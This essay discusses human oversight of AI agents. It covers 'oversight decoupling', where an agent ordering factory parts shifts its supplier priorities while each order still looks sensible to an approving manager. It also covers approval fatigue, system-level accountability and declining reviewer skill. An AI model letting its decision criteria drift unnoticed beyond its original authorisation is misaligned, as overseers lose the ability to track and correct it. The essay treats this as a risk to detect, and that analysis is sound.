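Lou, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Visioning Human–Agentic AI Teaming*, warn that people can lose control of an agent even while they agree with it about the state of the task. They call this oversight decoupling. Suppose an agent orders parts for a factory, and a manager sees every order and knows what is in stock. Over several months, the agent gives more weight to price and less to reliability. Each order looks sensible, so the manager approves it without noticing that the agent now chooses suppliers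 differently. The factory discovers the change when a cheap supplier fails to deliver.

This could happen even if the manager read every order carefully, so eliminating approval fatigue would not be enough. Lou and colleagues note that a model update, a new tool or information stored in an agent's memory can change its behaviour. They suggest that an agent should need new authorisation before it goes beyond the original task, commits resources irreversibly or passes work to outside systems. They also want agents to show their intermediate goals and the trade-offs they make.

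The paper is a theoretical commentary and has no data on how often oversight decoupling occurs. Managers can't see how their employees reach every decision either, and often judge them well enough by results. Showing people more of an agent's reasoning would give them more to read, which could worsen approval fatigue. A simple test would be to occasionally ask the manager to predict which supplier the agent will choose. If the predictions get worse while the approval rate stays high, the manager is probably losing track of how the agent decides.

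### Who answers for the result

Requiring a person to approve every important step does little for accountability if that person can't realistically judge the work. Someone who approves 1,000 actions a day, spending 15 seconds on each, would have little chance of preventing a disaster, even though they would be easy to blame for it.

Making a person responsible for work does not ensure that anyone checks it carefully. Emami and colleagues cite a review that found 100 invented citations in 51 papers accepted in 2025 by NeurIPS, a major machine-learning conference. All the papers had been through peer review, and their authors were responsible for what they submitted. That responsibility may have made some other authors more careful, but it did not prevent these errors.

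Agents also make it harder to decide who was at fault. As Lou and colleagues point out, a bad outcome may result from poor supervision, a change in the agent's behaviour or an incentive that rewarded speed. If the parts supplier fails, the factory could blame the manager who approved the orders, the engineer who updated the agent or the director who told everyone to cut costs.

It may therefore make more sense to hold somebody responsible for the system than for each action. That person would decide what the agent may do, which actions need approval and how often to audit it, and would have the authority to switch it off. The amount of human involvement need not grow with every action the agent takes, but the person must understand the work well enough to set sensible limits.

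### Who will be able to review later

That understanding may become scarcer if people learn their jobs with agents doing most of the work. Emami and colleagues, who are especially concerned about junior researchers, report that Shen and Tamkin (2026) found that dependence on AI coding assistants reduces people's conceptual understanding. But a beginner who asks the assistant for an explanation and then writes the program is likely to learn more than one who asks for the finished program.

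Skill can make a large difference to the value of review. Dissanayake and colleagues found that the advanced programmers they tested caught 57% of silent defects, while beginners caught 17%. If reviewers of the invoices differed as much, an advanced reviewer would save $5.50 per invoice and a beginner $1.50. A company that stopped training beginners could keep its good reviewers for years and then struggle to replace them when they retired.

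People don't need to keep every skill that machines take over. Few programmers can check the machine code their compilers produce, but this rarely matters, because compilers follow precise rules that specialists can test. Agents increasingly make choices that precise rules don't settle, such as which customers' complaints deserve an exception. People will probably need less practice at writing routine code and more at judging whether a program does what its users need. But it is hard to know how much of that judgement they can develop without writing programs themselves.

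Practice without an agent may not take much time. Four hours a month is 2.5% of a 160-hour working month. But the employer pays for it now, while the benefit comes years later and may go to a competitor who hires the person away. Professional bodies could spread the cost across employers by requiring such practice, as long as they also tested whether it worked.

Companies could find out whether skills are declining before their experienced staff retire. When each year's recruits have been in the job for two years, companies could plant the same kinds of errors in their work and see whether later groups catch fewer of them.
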